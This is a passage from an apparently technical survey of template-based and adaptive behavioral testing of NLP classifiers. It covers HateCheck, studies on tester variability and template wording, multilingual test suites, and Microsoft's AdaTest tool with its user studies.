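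Röttger and colleagues trained BERT on two collections of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 (BERT A below) and one of about 100,000 (BERT B). On held-out tweets, the models had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. F1 combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of that label's true cases that the model finds, and macro F1 averages the result over the labels. These scores are not high, but BERT was close to the best available for such tasks. Around the end of 2020, the researchers also tested two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

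They report accuracy. The table converts it to failure rates, in percent, to match the earlier tables.

| Test and example | Correct label | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion: "I hate [group]." | hateful | 11.4 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 92.1 |
| Hate that uses a negation: "[group] lives do not matter." | hateful | 15.0 | 39.3 | 3.6 | 97.1 |
| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die." | non-hateful | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
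| Positive statement: "I love [group]." | non-hateful | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Abuse of objects: "I really can't stand cauliflower." | non-hateful | 12.3 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Whole suite | | 36.8 | 39.8 | 23.4 | 66.8 |

SiftNinja labeled almost everything non-hateful, so its low failure rate on negated hate doesn't show that it handles negation. The other three models recognized most explicit hate but also labeled sentences that reject it as hateful. BERT A did fairly well on hateful sentences that use negation, such as "[group] lives do not matter", but those sentences alone can't show whether a model understands negation. A model that reacted only to the group's name would also label them hateful, and BERT A labeled 79% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two [group]" hateful.

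The results in the bottom row depend on the mix of cases. About 69% of the suite is hateful, so a program that labeled every case hateful would fail only 31.2% of the cases and beat both BERT models. Only 5% to 6% of the tweets in the models' training data were hateful.

The templates can also be used to compare groups, because the sentences differ only in the group's name. BERT A got 35% of the cases about women right and between 69% and 74% of those about each other group. BERT B did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37% right. The two models have the same design, so the training data probably account for most of the difference.

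As with CheckList's MFTs, these failure rates don't show how many of the errors were confident. Perspective returns a score from 0 to 100%, and Röttger and colleagues counted anything above 50% as hateful. Perspective could therefore have reached its 96% failure rate on negated hate by giving every sentence it got wrong a score of 55%.

### Five testers and one model

One team wrote HateCheck, so it can't show how much the results depend on who writes the tests. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (2021), Bhatt, Jain and colleagues had five people test the same model, an offensive-content detector that Microsoft had developed for internal use. Microsoft had trained it on 481,000 examples, and it had an F1 score of 79.9 on 10,000 held-out examples.

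The researchers first wrote a document defining what the model should catch. It covered insults to individuals and groups, offensive statements that use a negation, violence, requests for unsafe information such as how to make illegal drugs, sexual content, and offensive text containing typos. The five testers then worked independently from the document, each writing 18 to 25 templates. No two testers wrote the same template, and any two testers' sets shared less than 0.02% of their generated sentences.

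The table gives the same model's failure rates, in percent, on three of the sets. The first tester's ranges cover several subtypes that the researchers reported separately.

| Capability | First tester | Second tester | Third tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults to individuals and groups | 22.8 to 47.4 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Negation | 32.1 to 46.2 | 2.6 | 18.3 |
| Violence | 18.7 | 0.2 | 21.0 |
| Unsafe requests | 6.0 | 28.3 | no templates |
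| Typos and added punctuation | 42.6 to 59.1 | 24.2 | 35.3 |
| All, weighted by number of sentences | 38.0 | 20.1 | 28.2 |

The overall rates for the other two testers were 26% and 34%. The spread from 20% to 38% is wide enough to matter, but the individual rows are more worrying. Using the same definitions, the first tester would have told the developers to work on negation and not to worry much about unsafe requests, while the second would have told them the opposite.

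Bhatt and colleagues next made five retrained versions of the model, each with about 50,000 added sentences from a different tester's templates, and ran each version on all five testers' sets. The first version failed 4% of unseen sentences from the templates it had trained on, and the others failed 0.01% or less. On other testers' sets, the failure rate fell in all 20 comparisons, but the average fell only from about 29% to 21%, and the smallest drop was a quarter of a percentage point. So a bug that seems fixed when developers rerun their own templates may be mostly intact, and someone else's templates are a much better check.

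The held-out F1 score stayed between 79.7 and 80.4. Bhatt and colleagues infer that the held-out set contained few sentences of the kinds the testers wrote. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if such sentences were also rare among the posts the detector has to screen, and the study doesn't measure how common they are there.

Bhatt and colleagues asked only for offensive sentences, whereas HateCheck also includes harmless ones. They considered a missed offensive post worse than a false alarm and thought that harmless text follows no pattern a template could capture. Even the negated insults, such as "Hitler was not brutal", are offensive under their definitions, so a model that flagged everything would pass every test. The sentences added in retraining were all offensive too, so part of the improvement on other people's datasets may come from the model becoming quicker to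 flag any short sentence about a person or group. Precision on the held-out set hardly changed, which is evidence against a general shift of this kind, but the shift could still exist for short sentences like those in the templates.

The testers spent most of their effort writing templates. They produced five to seven an hour, and a full set took between half a working day and two days. They knew roughly as much as someone who has taken graduate courses in NLP, and they said it was hard to start from nothing. They had to think up lists of offensive words before they could write a template, and because they couldn't see the model's answers as they worked, they didn't know which templates were finding failures. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that software should draft templates from a few examples and people should check them.

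### Rewording the same test

Two testers may get different results because they thought of different things to test, or because they worded roughly the same content differently. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) examined the effect of wording in templates that earlier researchers had used to measure social bias.

One of those templates is "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." The software fills the first slot with pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter", and a sentiment model should give both sentences the same score. The original researchers used a paired t-test to decide whether male or female sentences scored higher. This test checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would explain. Seshadri and colleagues reworded the template as "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation"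 and ran the test again.

They did the same for three other tasks. They changed tense or punctuation, substituted synonyms, switched between active and passive voice, or added a few words, and a small group of NLP experts voted on which versions to keep. The researchers did not search for wordings that would alter the result. They always tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned for every task except filling in blanks.

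| Task | Original templates | Rewordings | Measure | Original result | Reworded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 7 | 40 | which gender scores higher, if either | male, for 6 of 7 | different verdict for 13 of 40 |
| Natural language inference | 1 | 3 | share of "neutral" answers for women minus share for men | −0.114 | 0.028 on average |
| Toxic language | 5 | 43 | uneven misses across groups | 1.22 | 2.77 |
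| Filling in a blank | 1 | 4 | positive traits linked more to men | 21.7% | 52.5% on average |

The toxicity measure is Σᵢ |FNR − FNRᵢ|, where FNR is the share of all toxic sentences that the model misses and FNRᵢ is the share it misses among those naming group i. It is zero if the model misses the same share for every group.

The last task gives the most extreme result. With "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model linked 21.7% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. The share was 66.5% in the past tense and 6.1% with "can be described as". Two researchers could choose different templates in good faith, and one could report that the model favors men while the other reports that it strongly favors women.

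One defense of templates is that some of the rewordings change the meaning. Seshadri and colleagues say that a rewording only needed to convey something similar. They turned "[PERSON] feels [EMOTIONAL STATE]" into "[PERSON] is dealing with a/an [EMOTIONAL SITUATION WORD] situation", which needs a different list of words and describes the person's circumstances instead of a feeling. It is somewhat reasonable for a model to treat the two differently.

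The percentages can also make a change look bigger than it is. The paper's headline 81% fall for natural language inference was in an already small gap in average probability, which went from 0.037 in one direction to 0.007 in the other.

The sentiment result also holds up better than "13 of 40" suggests. Nine of those 13 changes were from a significant difference to an insignificant one, which may need only a small shift in the numbers. Of the 40 rewordings, 28 gave significantly higher scores to male sentences, and just one gave higher scores to female sentences. All the wordings together support the same conclusion as the original seven templates, though with less certainty about how strong the bias is. This supports Seshadri and colleagues' recommendation to use many more varied templates, but it doesn't justify the two measures that relied on a single template.

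One wording is enough to show that a model has a fault. If the score changes when "my son" becomes "my daughter", that is a failure even if the model passes on a passive version of the sentence. But developers also use bias scores to choose between two models or to check one against a limit, and a score that moves from 6% to 67% when the verb changes is close to useless for those purposes.

### Other languages and their costs

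A template must be reworded when it moves to another language. Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, point out that a French adjective must agree in gender with the person it describes, as in "Julien est grand" and "Juliette est grande". CheckList's software can choose between "a" and "an", but it cannot make distant parts of a sentence agree.

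*XTREME-R* (2021), a collection of tests for multilingual models, includes about 550 words of templates and slot fillers that people translated from English into 49 languages. The translations cost $4,360, or about $89 per language. Some sentences came out stilted, such as a Japanese question that means roughly "Who is more not calm?"

*Multilingual CheckList* (K, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways for native speakers to produce test templates. Six Hindi-speaking software developers, two per method, wrote templates from scratch, translated English ones or corrected drafts generated by software. The software fills in an English template, machine-translates the sentences and looks for Hindi words that alternate in the same position. It treats those words as the contents of a slot, then picks a small set of templates that covers all the translated sentences.

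The target model was XLM-R, a multilingual model fine-tuned only on English examples. The total times in the table are the paper's average time per template multiplied by the average number of templates.

| | From scratch | Translated | Machine draft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: minutes per template | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment: templates | 17 | 44.5 | 86 |
| Sentiment: total minutes | 91 | 92 | 152 |
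| Sentiment: failure rate | 6.7% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| Inference: minutes per template | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Inference: templates | 16 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Inference: total minutes | 75 | 83 | 98 |
| Inference: failure rate | 60.3% | 53.4% | 45.1% |

K and colleagues recommend correcting machine drafts because it takes the least time per template. But the software turned each English sentiment template into about three Hindi ones, since one Hindi pattern often can't hold all the translations. The people correcting the drafts therefore spent more time in total than the people who translated the same English originals by hand, but they produced more templates, and more varied ones.

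The failure rates are harder to interpret. K and colleagues treat a higher rate as a sign of a more useful test, though they acknowledge that a model may also fail because a sentence is ungrammatical. About a third of the machine drafts needed substantial correction or removal. One draft turned "the service is poor" into a statement that the service lacked money. Yet the overall failure rate for sentiment was 19.3% before the corrections and 19.7% after them, so K and colleagues conclude that uncorrected drafts are good enough when no native speaker is available. This seems reasonable for a rough overall figure but riskier for a single capability. In Gujarati, correcting the drafts lowered the failure rate on vocabulary from 39% to 29%, so a tester relying on the uncorrected drafts would have blamed the model for the extra failures.

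Translated tests also reflect only what the English test writers thought of. The developers who wrote Hindi templates from scratch used Indian names, while the other methods kept Western ones. No translation of an English suite would contain a test of Swahili time, which counts the hours from sunrise, so that 11:30 in the morning is 5:30. Hlavnova and Ruder wrote tests of such features and built software that handles grammatical agreement. The software can use a program that inflects words automatically, but that program's accuracy ranges from above 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic, so they listed all the forms by hand for their experiments.

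The tests covered five Google models in 12 languages, with 2,000 cases per template. The strongest model, PaLM 2, got 98.1% right in English and 83.9% in Swahili. PaLM-S, a much smaller model, got 66.5% in English and 23.4% in Swahili. PaLM 2 correctly answered only 69% of the questions on Swahili time.

One Finnish result looks suspicious. On comparisons that involve a condition ("if the apartment were smaller, she would buy it"), PaLM 2 got 90.6% right in English and exactly 0% in Finnish, although it scored at least 99% on eight of the nine other kinds of Finnish test. The model may fail on this construction, or the template or list of accepted answers could contain a mistake that affects all 2,000 cases. Someone who reads Finnish would have to check the outputs to find out.

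Extending HateCheck to ten more languages, among them Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Polish, took the most labor. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) hired native speakers with experience of hate speech research or labeling. These experts adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, since insults and idioms rarely have direct equivalents, and they chose the protected groups to suit each language. More than 120 annotators checked the resulting 36,582 cases, three to a case. Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, commissioned the work.

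The researchers trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. It reached macro F1 scores of 84.7, 76.3 and 73.3 on held-out posts in those languages, but scored between 68 and 70 in all three on the new suite. Despite its strong held-out score in Spanish, it failed nearly two-thirds of the Spanish sentences that reject hate and more than half of those that express hate with a slur. Across the ten languages, it failed between 56% and 90% of the negated hate. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a suite for Hindi, added six kinds of multilingual test to 28 from the English original, and every model tested did very poorly on the new ones.

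The annotators of the multilingual suite disagreed with the intended labels more often than the English annotators had, but this time the researchers kept the disputed cases. Their language experts reviewed these cases and decided that in the vast majority the annotators had failed to apply the guidelines, for instance by missing obvious slurs. The researchers kept the experts' labels and also published the annotators' votes, so that users who trust the majority vote more can filter the cases themselves.

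## 2022: AdaTest, in which a language model proposes and a person selects

The five people who wrote offensive-content templates for Bhatt and colleagues found it hard to start from nothing, and they couldn't see the detector's answers while they worked. AdaTest, a tool from Microsoft Research, addresses both complaints. A language model (the generator) writes candidate test cases, the software immediately runs them through the model under test (the target model) and sorts the results, and a person keeps the good cases.

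Two years after Ribeiro led the work on CheckList, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) published *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, which divides the work of testing between a language model and a person. The model can quickly produce hundreds of test cases, many of them invalid. People write test cases slowly but can usually tell at a glance whether one is valid. The paper used GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI trained to continue whatever text it receives, though the software also works with other models. In user studies, testers found failures about five to ten times as fast as with older tools.

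AdaTest has two parts. The Testing Loop searches for failures. The Debugging Loop uses them to retrain the target model, then repeats the search on the retrained model.

### Test cases, scores and topics

A test case in AdaTest consists of an input, or a pair of inputs, and an expectation about the output. As in CheckList, the expectation can be a particular label or a relation between two outputs. It can also rule out a label. For "It's not bad", the tester can specify that the sentiment is not negative without deciding whether it is neutral or positive. For generated text, the expectation can be a property of the output. For example, a Portuguese translation of "The cake's icing" should not contain "cereja", the word for cherry.

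AdaTest runs each case through the target model to get a failure score, which is high if the model fails the case and low if it passes. The score can be a simple pass or fail, but a continuous number is more useful because it shows how close the case is to failing. In the paper's main example, a sentiment model chooses between positive, neutral and negative, and the expected result for every case is "not negative". The score is the probability that the model gives to "negative".

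The paper also describes this score as the model's "margin of confidence" for negative, which usually means the gap between that label's probability and the next highest. The probability and the margin can rank borderline cases differently. Suppose a model gives one sentence 0.48 for negative and 0.50 for neutral, and another 0.40 for negative, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for positive. The first sentence passes and the second fails, but the first has the higher probability of "negative". The margins are −0.02 and 0.05, which correctly ranks the failing sentence higher. For confident errors the choice hardly matters, because a probability of 0.97 always gives a margin of at least 0.94.

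The tester keeps accepted cases in a tree of topics, like folders on a computer. A topic called /Sensitive might contain /Sensitive/Racial and /Sensitive/Immigration, each with its own cases. CheckList's capabilities can serve as the top level, and the tester adds narrower topics as failures turn up. The tester can later run the same cases on the next version of the model.

### One round of the Testing Loop

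1. The tester opens a topic.
2. The software chooses saved cases from that topic, seven by default, and writes them into a prompt as a list.
3. GPT-3 continues the list with a new item. The software requests many such continuations separately, typically 25 to 150.
4. The software runs every proposal through the target model and sorts the proposals by failure score, highest first.
5. The tester reads the top few, accepts those that are valid, high-scoring and on topic, and files them, sometimes in a new subtopic.
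6. The accepted cases become candidates for the next prompt.

The prompt contains almost nothing besides the seven cases. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried adding instructions and found that sparser prompts worked better. If all seven cases have the same expectation, the software omits it from the prompt. For a topic on disappointed hopes, the prompt would be a list of sentences such as "I expected to love this, but I did not" and "We were hopeful, but disappointed". In the paper's example, GPT-3 continues this list with "This movie was not as good as I expected." Seven examples were enough to steer GPT-3 but few enough to keep its proposals varied. Asking for one item at a time also helps, since language models tend to drift toward a single subject when they write a long list.

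The choice of the seven cases steers the search. The software gives each saved case a rating, which is the product of several factors, and moves the case with the highest rating into the prompt. It then repeats the process until the prompt is full. The factors are:

- **Topic.** Cases from other topics have a very low rating, so the software uses them only when the current topic is empty or nearly empty. Cases in subtopics also have a low rating, because the tester has already explored those areas.
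- **Failure score.** Among cases in the topic, this matters most. Cases that the target model fails, or nearly fails, are the likeliest to lead to more failures.
- **Noise.** The software adds a random amount to each score, with a spread of one standard deviation, so that cases with similar scores have similar chances.
- **Skipping.** The software passes over a case at random 25% of the time. Noise alone would rarely dislodge a failure that scored far above everything else, and that case would then appear in every prompt.
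- **Dissimilarity.** A case loses rating if it resembles one already in the prompt. To measure this, the software uses RoBERTa to turn each case into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

As an invented example of the last factor, suppose the penalty multiplies a case's score by one minus its similarity to the nearest case already chosen, and the software has just picked a failure that scored 0.95. A near copy with a score of 0.93 and a similarity of 0.98 drops to about 0.02. A different sentence with a score of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.80 drops to 0.12, so it goes into the prompt next.

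The software then reverses the list to put the strongest failure last, because text near the end of a prompt has more influence on what a language model writes. It also divides each round's proposals among several different prompts, as far as it can without increasing computation by more than half.

A new topic has no cases to put in the prompt, so the software borrows cases from nearby topics, labels each with its place in the tree, and asks GPT-3 for a case under the new topic's name. This works better for narrow topics. At the top of the tree, where a good proposal must fit none of the existing topics, most suggestions may be useless.

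### From passing cases to confident errors

Ribeiro and Lundberg demonstrate the loop on Microsoft's sentiment service, starting from CheckList's fairness cases. As in 2020, sentences such as "I am a black woman" and "I am an Asian man" revealed no failures. After one round of proposals, they found that the service labeled "I am a racial minority" negative. A CheckList tester who filled a template with the names of groups probably would not have written that sentence.

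In the same round, the language model proposed "I am tired of being silenced", again with the expectation "not negative". The service correctly labeled it negative, so the tester ignored the case. The tester filed the valid proposals under /Sensitive/Racial and /Sensitive/Immigration and opened the immigration topic, which so far had only borderline failures. The next round produced stronger ones, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". A few more rounds led to topics on homelessness, illness and disability, where the service made confident errors on sentences like "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing".

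For example, one tester accepted four sentences in turn, each with a higher failure score than the last. All four are negative, so the failure score is the probability that the service gave to "positive". "This is not good" scored 0, "I didn't think the pizza was any good" scored 0.28, a similar complaint about Thai escargot scored 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 0.94.

The target model handles the simplest negation perfectly, so a tester who tried a few sentences like the first one would probably move on. The pizza sentence scores higher, and once it is in the prompt, GPT-3 writes more sentences that begin "I didn't think the". Some of these score lower than the pizza sentence and some higher, but the tester mostly sees and keeps the higher ones, so the next round starts with higher-scoring sentences. In a post introducing the tool, Microsoft says that bugs like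 these are obvious once someone sees them but hard to find by hand, because they occur only with very specific phrasings.

When the expected label is right, the failure score is the probability the tested model gives to a wrong label, so sorting by this score puts the model's most confident mistake at the top of the valid proposals. A company that sent only predictions with confidence below 0.80 to a human reviewer would never check the review about the eggs.

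The sorting also reduces how much the tester has to read. Suppose 2% of GPT-3's proposals in a topic are valid cases that the target model gets confidently wrong. A tester who reads ten proposals at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one such case. With 100 proposals, the chance that there is at least one is 87%, and if it ranks among the top ten, the tester finds it by reading ten sentences.

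This depends on the target model returning useful probabilities. If a service returns only a label, all passing cases get the same score, and the software can't rank the pizza sentence as closer to failure than "This is not good". The same problem arises if a model's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1. The software can still collect failures, but it can't use the scores of passing cases to guide its search toward them.

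### The comparison with Markov-chain sampling

Ribeiro and Lundberg compare the loop to Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. In the standard version, the program starts at some point x and proposes a nearby point x′. It accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, p(x′) q(x | x′) / (p(x) q(x′ | x))),

where p is the distribution it wants to sample from and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If it rejects the proposal, it stays at x and counts x again. Under fairly mild conditions, after enough steps the program visits each region in proportion to its probability under p.

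AdaTest resembles this in that each proposal depends on what the tester has already accepted, and the generator doesn't have to be accurate because a later step rejects bad proposals. Ribeiro and Lundberg claim only that the two are "similar in spirit". AdaTest doesn't have the same guarantee, because no one defines p and the tester doesn't accept cases with a calculated probability. If p were proportional to the failure score and proposals were equally likely in both directions, a sampler at a case scoring 0.6 would accept a proposal scoring 0.3 half the time. An AdaTest tester would probably never see that proposal, because it would be far down the list.

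Elsewhere in the paper, Ribeiro and Lundberg call the process "hill climbing", which fits better. It also resembles evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, combines the fittest ones and adds some randomness to preserve variety. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a general method of this kind, in which a program puts several "parent" texts into a prompt and treats the language model's continuation as their offspring. In AdaTest, the saved cases are the population and the failure score is the fitness, while the noise, skipping and dissimilarity penalty provide variety. In AdaTest, though, a person removes candidates that have high fitness for the wrong reason.

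A tester can't use an AdaTest tree to estimate how often the model under test fails, as they could with a true sample, since they chose the tree's cases partly because the model failed on them.

Testers also can't use a tree built against one model to compare it fairly with another. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran their small tree on Google's sentiment service, the immigration topic revealed no failures. But one round of proposals aimed at Google's service produced new failures, including "I am an immigrant myself", which the service labeled negative. The earlier result did not show that Google's service handled the subject better than Microsoft's. To compare the two services fairly, a tester would have to search each one with the same effort, or write the cases without looking at either model's answers.

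### Why a person has to check the failures

GPT-3 imitates the sentences in the prompt, but it can't reliably keep to the expectation behind them. When all seven cases share an expectation, the prompt leaves it out. Each sentence GPT-3 proposes is given the topic's expectation, whether or not it fits. This is how "I am tired of being silenced" came to have the expectation "not negative".

A few such mistakes can account for most of the apparent failures. Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 proposals, 10 of them with a wrong expectation, and the target model labels 95% of all sentences correctly. On average, the model mislabels 4.5 of the 90 valid cases, which are real failures. It also labels 9.5 of the 10 invalid cases correctly, but these count as failures because the correct labels contradict the wrong expectations. About two thirds of the 14 apparent failures are therefore spurious.

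In general, if a share q of the proposals is invalid and the target model's accuracy is a, the spurious share of the apparent failures is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

The calculation assumes that the target model is equally accurate on valid and invalid cases and that every error on a valid case counts as a failure. In the table, q stays at 10% and the target model's accuracy varies.

| Target model's accuracy (invented figures) | Real failures per 100 proposals | Spurious failures | Spurious share |
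|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| 80% | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 92% |

Half of the apparent failures are spurious when the generator's rate of invalid cases equals the target model's error rate. If the generator's rate is higher, most of them are spurious. A better target model therefore makes the tester's checking more important, even though it leaves fewer real failures to find.

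The first row shows why the tester's work can get easier during a session. A tested model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on a particular kind of sentence. Once the tester has found that kind and given it a topic, most of the listed failures are real. Checking takes the most work at the start, when proposals range widely and the tested model gets nearly all of them right.

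Sorting by failure score doesn't remove invalid cases and may concentrate them near the top. A good model is usually confident when it is right, so an invalid case that it labels correctly tends to have a high score. In a screenshot of AdaTest showing about 100 proposals for the topic on negated praise, a valid failure appears directly above an invalid one. The model labeled both sentences positive with high confidence, but the lower one does express a positive opinion.

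Without a person, the errors would also compound. Suppose the software put apparent failures unfiltered into the next prompt, and GPT-3 produced invalid cases in the same proportion as the prompt contained them. About 68% of the next 100 proposals would be invalid, and roughly 64 of the 66 apparent failures would be spurious. The search would move toward sentences that really are negative, because those most reliably get a high probability of "negative".

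The tester doesn't have to be perfect, but mistakes matter here too. If a tester misjudged 10% of the 14 apparent failures, the accepted set would contain about four real failures and one spurious one, an error rate of about 19%.

### Spurious failures in practice

Ribeiro and Lundberg say that a language model's proposals are often invalid but give no rate for GPT-3. The closest measurement concerns older tools that replace words in existing sentences and keep the original label. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, used four such tools, including CheckList's, to generate 8,000 cases for sentiment, inference and duplicate-question models. The models failed 3,262 of them. Three people judged each of 500 sampled failures, and in 44% of these the change had altered the correct label. For example, one tool replaced "frustrating" with "sparkling" in a film review but kept the label "negative".

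That is comparable to the 38% of violations that Cho and colleagues found to be false when they checked theirs by hand. Neither figure carries over directly to AdaTest, since a language model that writes whole sentences makes different mistakes from a program that swaps words. Huang and colleagues also built an automatic filter that scores how much a change alters the meaning and how natural the result sounds. Filtering reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%, which would save a tester time, though a tester would still be needed.

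Ordinary benchmarks show the same effect now that models get most of their questions right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) examines every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong in samples from 15 older benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures were due to wrong or ambiguous answers and badly written questions. The other failures were real, and some were on very easy questions. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and asks what "it" means. Most of the models chose the pen. A developer who assumed that all the errors were label noise would have missed these real failures.

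Checking where the strongest models disagree with a benchmark's official answers has become a fairly good way to find mistakes in the benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They ranked the questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the official answer wrong for 89 of the top 100 questions. That figure is too high if GPT-5.4 shares mistakes with the ten models.

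OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) relies on human experts instead. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The flawed problems found in this audit make up only about 16% of the whole set, but they are common among the failures because a strong model solves most of the sound problems.

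### The Debugging Loop

When the tester has collected enough failures, the Debugging Loop uses them to repair the target model. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tune the model (continue its training) on an equal mixture of the new cases and the original training data, which is included to keep the model from forgetting its main task. The tester then runs the Testing Loop on the repaired model.

Once a model has been trained on test cases, they are no longer a good test of it. Replacing handwritten cases takes a lot of work, but AdaTest can produce new ones in a few minutes.

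Searching again matters because a repair can introduce a new fault. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a large RoBERTa sentiment model on their tree, which included neutral statements about immigration that the model had labeled negative. The retrained model labeled those statements correctly. But when the researchers ran the Testing Loop again, they found that the model now labeled almost every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban" and "I am against all deportations". This simple rule fits all the new training cases on the subject. Models learn similar shortcuts from crowd workers' habits, but here the tester supplied the misleading data.

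The researchers then fine-tuned the model again on both sets of cases, and it labeled both kinds of statement correctly. If they had rerun only the original cases after the first repair, they would have seen a perfect score.

The second set of cases also depends on a decision about the task. Someone could reasonably say that "I am against all deportations" expresses opposition but not negative sentiment, since the writer may be defending people they care about. Microsoft acknowledges that the expected label is right only for some uses, such as detecting whether a writer is for or against something. GPT-3 can propose the sentence and the target model can label it, but a person has to decide what the product is for.

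Microsoft says that a few rounds greatly reduce the number of new faults, but that some shortcuts may remain. In their experiments, Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when it became difficult to find more failures. How soon that happens depends on the model being tested, what GPT-3 proposes, and which topics the tester thinks to open.

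## What the AdaTest experiments showed

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with two other ways of finding failures. People who work on machine learning used either AdaTest or CheckList's templates, and people with no technical background used either AdaTest or a page where they typed sentences and watched the target model's answer change. The researchers also gave AdaTest to a bilingual speaker and two product teams, and tested whether repairs made with the Debugging Loop caused new faults.

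### Experts with templates or with AdaTest

Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP. Each tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model that suggested the next words of a text. They tested each model on two topics with each of two tools, for a total of eight tasks of eight minutes each. For each task, they received a topic and four sample cases that the model passed, and tried to find as many failures on that topic as they could.

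Participants used the tools in random order. Ribeiro and Lundberg also built a web page for CheckList that scored each case immediately, as AdaTest does. Without this page, some of AdaTest's advantage might have come from a better interface.

After removing invalid cases and near-duplicates, the researchers found that testers discovered about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, on both models and all topics. They report one exception among 80 combinations of person and task, but those 80 count each tool separately, so there were 40 comparisons. In the exception, AdaTest was behind by a single case. Ten people is a small sample, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

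The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because eight minutes is very little time to write templates. In the two earlier user studies of CheckList, writing one test or template took roughly 9 to 12 minutes. The testers here already had a topic and examples, which would have sped them up, but many probably finished only one or two templates per task. The time needed to write a template would matter less in a longer session.

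The comparison also depends on the rule for removing near-duplicates. Templates produce similar sentences by design, so removing near-duplicates probably removes more of CheckList's failures than AdaTest's. Some such rule is necessary, since 50 failing sentences that differ only in a noun are one discovery. But Ribeiro and Lundberg don't explain what they treated as a near-duplicate, and a rule that removed fewer sentences would have narrowed the gap between the two tools.

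### Failures where CheckList had found almost none

The two sentiment topics were clear positives, such as "I really like this place", and negated positives, such as "I didn't think the food was that good". Earlier CheckList tests of the same service had covered both topics. The CheckList paper reported a failure rate of 4% for a test that included clear positives, and Ribeiro and Lundberg give 0% for negated positives. The participants still found many failures. The service labeled "I really like this place" neutral, "Everything was freaking sensational" negative, and both "I didn't think the food was that good" and "I couldn't wait to leave" positive.

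Small changes in wording could determine whether a test exposed a failure. The service correctly labeled "I really liked this place" positive, so a tester whose template used only the past tense would have seen no problem. It labeled "I will not be coming back" negative, but positive when the sentence continued with "I am sure I can find a better place". Ribeiro and Lundberg say that testers explored a much wider variety of behaviors with AdaTest because they no longer had to write each variation themselves.

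A model can have a low failure rate and still have many failures. If people could write a million sentences on a topic and the model mislabeled 1% of them, there would be 10,000 failures to find. CheckList's failure rate is the share of sentences in one test that the model gets wrong, whereas the number in the AdaTest study comes from a search designed to move toward failures.

The service may also have changed between the two studies. Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. According to *Previous updates for Azure Language in Foundry Tools*, Microsoft announced a new model version in May 2020 that updated the languages sentiment analysis supported. Microsoft's *What's new* lists a further sentiment model, with better predictions, that was available in preview from November 2021 and generally available from February 2022. Ribeiro and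 Lundberg's paper, presented in May 2022, doesn't name the version they used. Customers had to request the preview explicitly, so any testing before February 2022 probably used an older model.

An update can improve average accuracy and still cause new errors on particular sentences, so some of these failures may not have existed in 2019. Running CheckList's old tests again during the user study would have settled this. The change doesn't undermine the comparison between the tools as long as both groups of tasks used the same version.

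### People without a technical background

For the other user study, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 people in the United States, half of whom described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. The participants varied in age and occupation, and none had a background in programming, data science or machine learning. They tested Perspective, the toxicity service also included in HateCheck's results, by looking for harmless political statements that it labeled toxic.

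The two topics were left-wing and right-wing opinions. The researchers asked participants to write only statements they would feel comfortable posting online, so that any failure could affect them directly. For the opposing side's topic, participants had to write as someone who held those views.

The alternative tool was an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people try to write examples that fool a model. The improved version updated the model's prediction at every keystroke, which made trial and error much faster. On each topic, participants used it for five minutes and then AdaTest for ten.

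Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Microsoft's post announcing the tool, *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, gives the more cautious figure of "up to a tenfold improvement".

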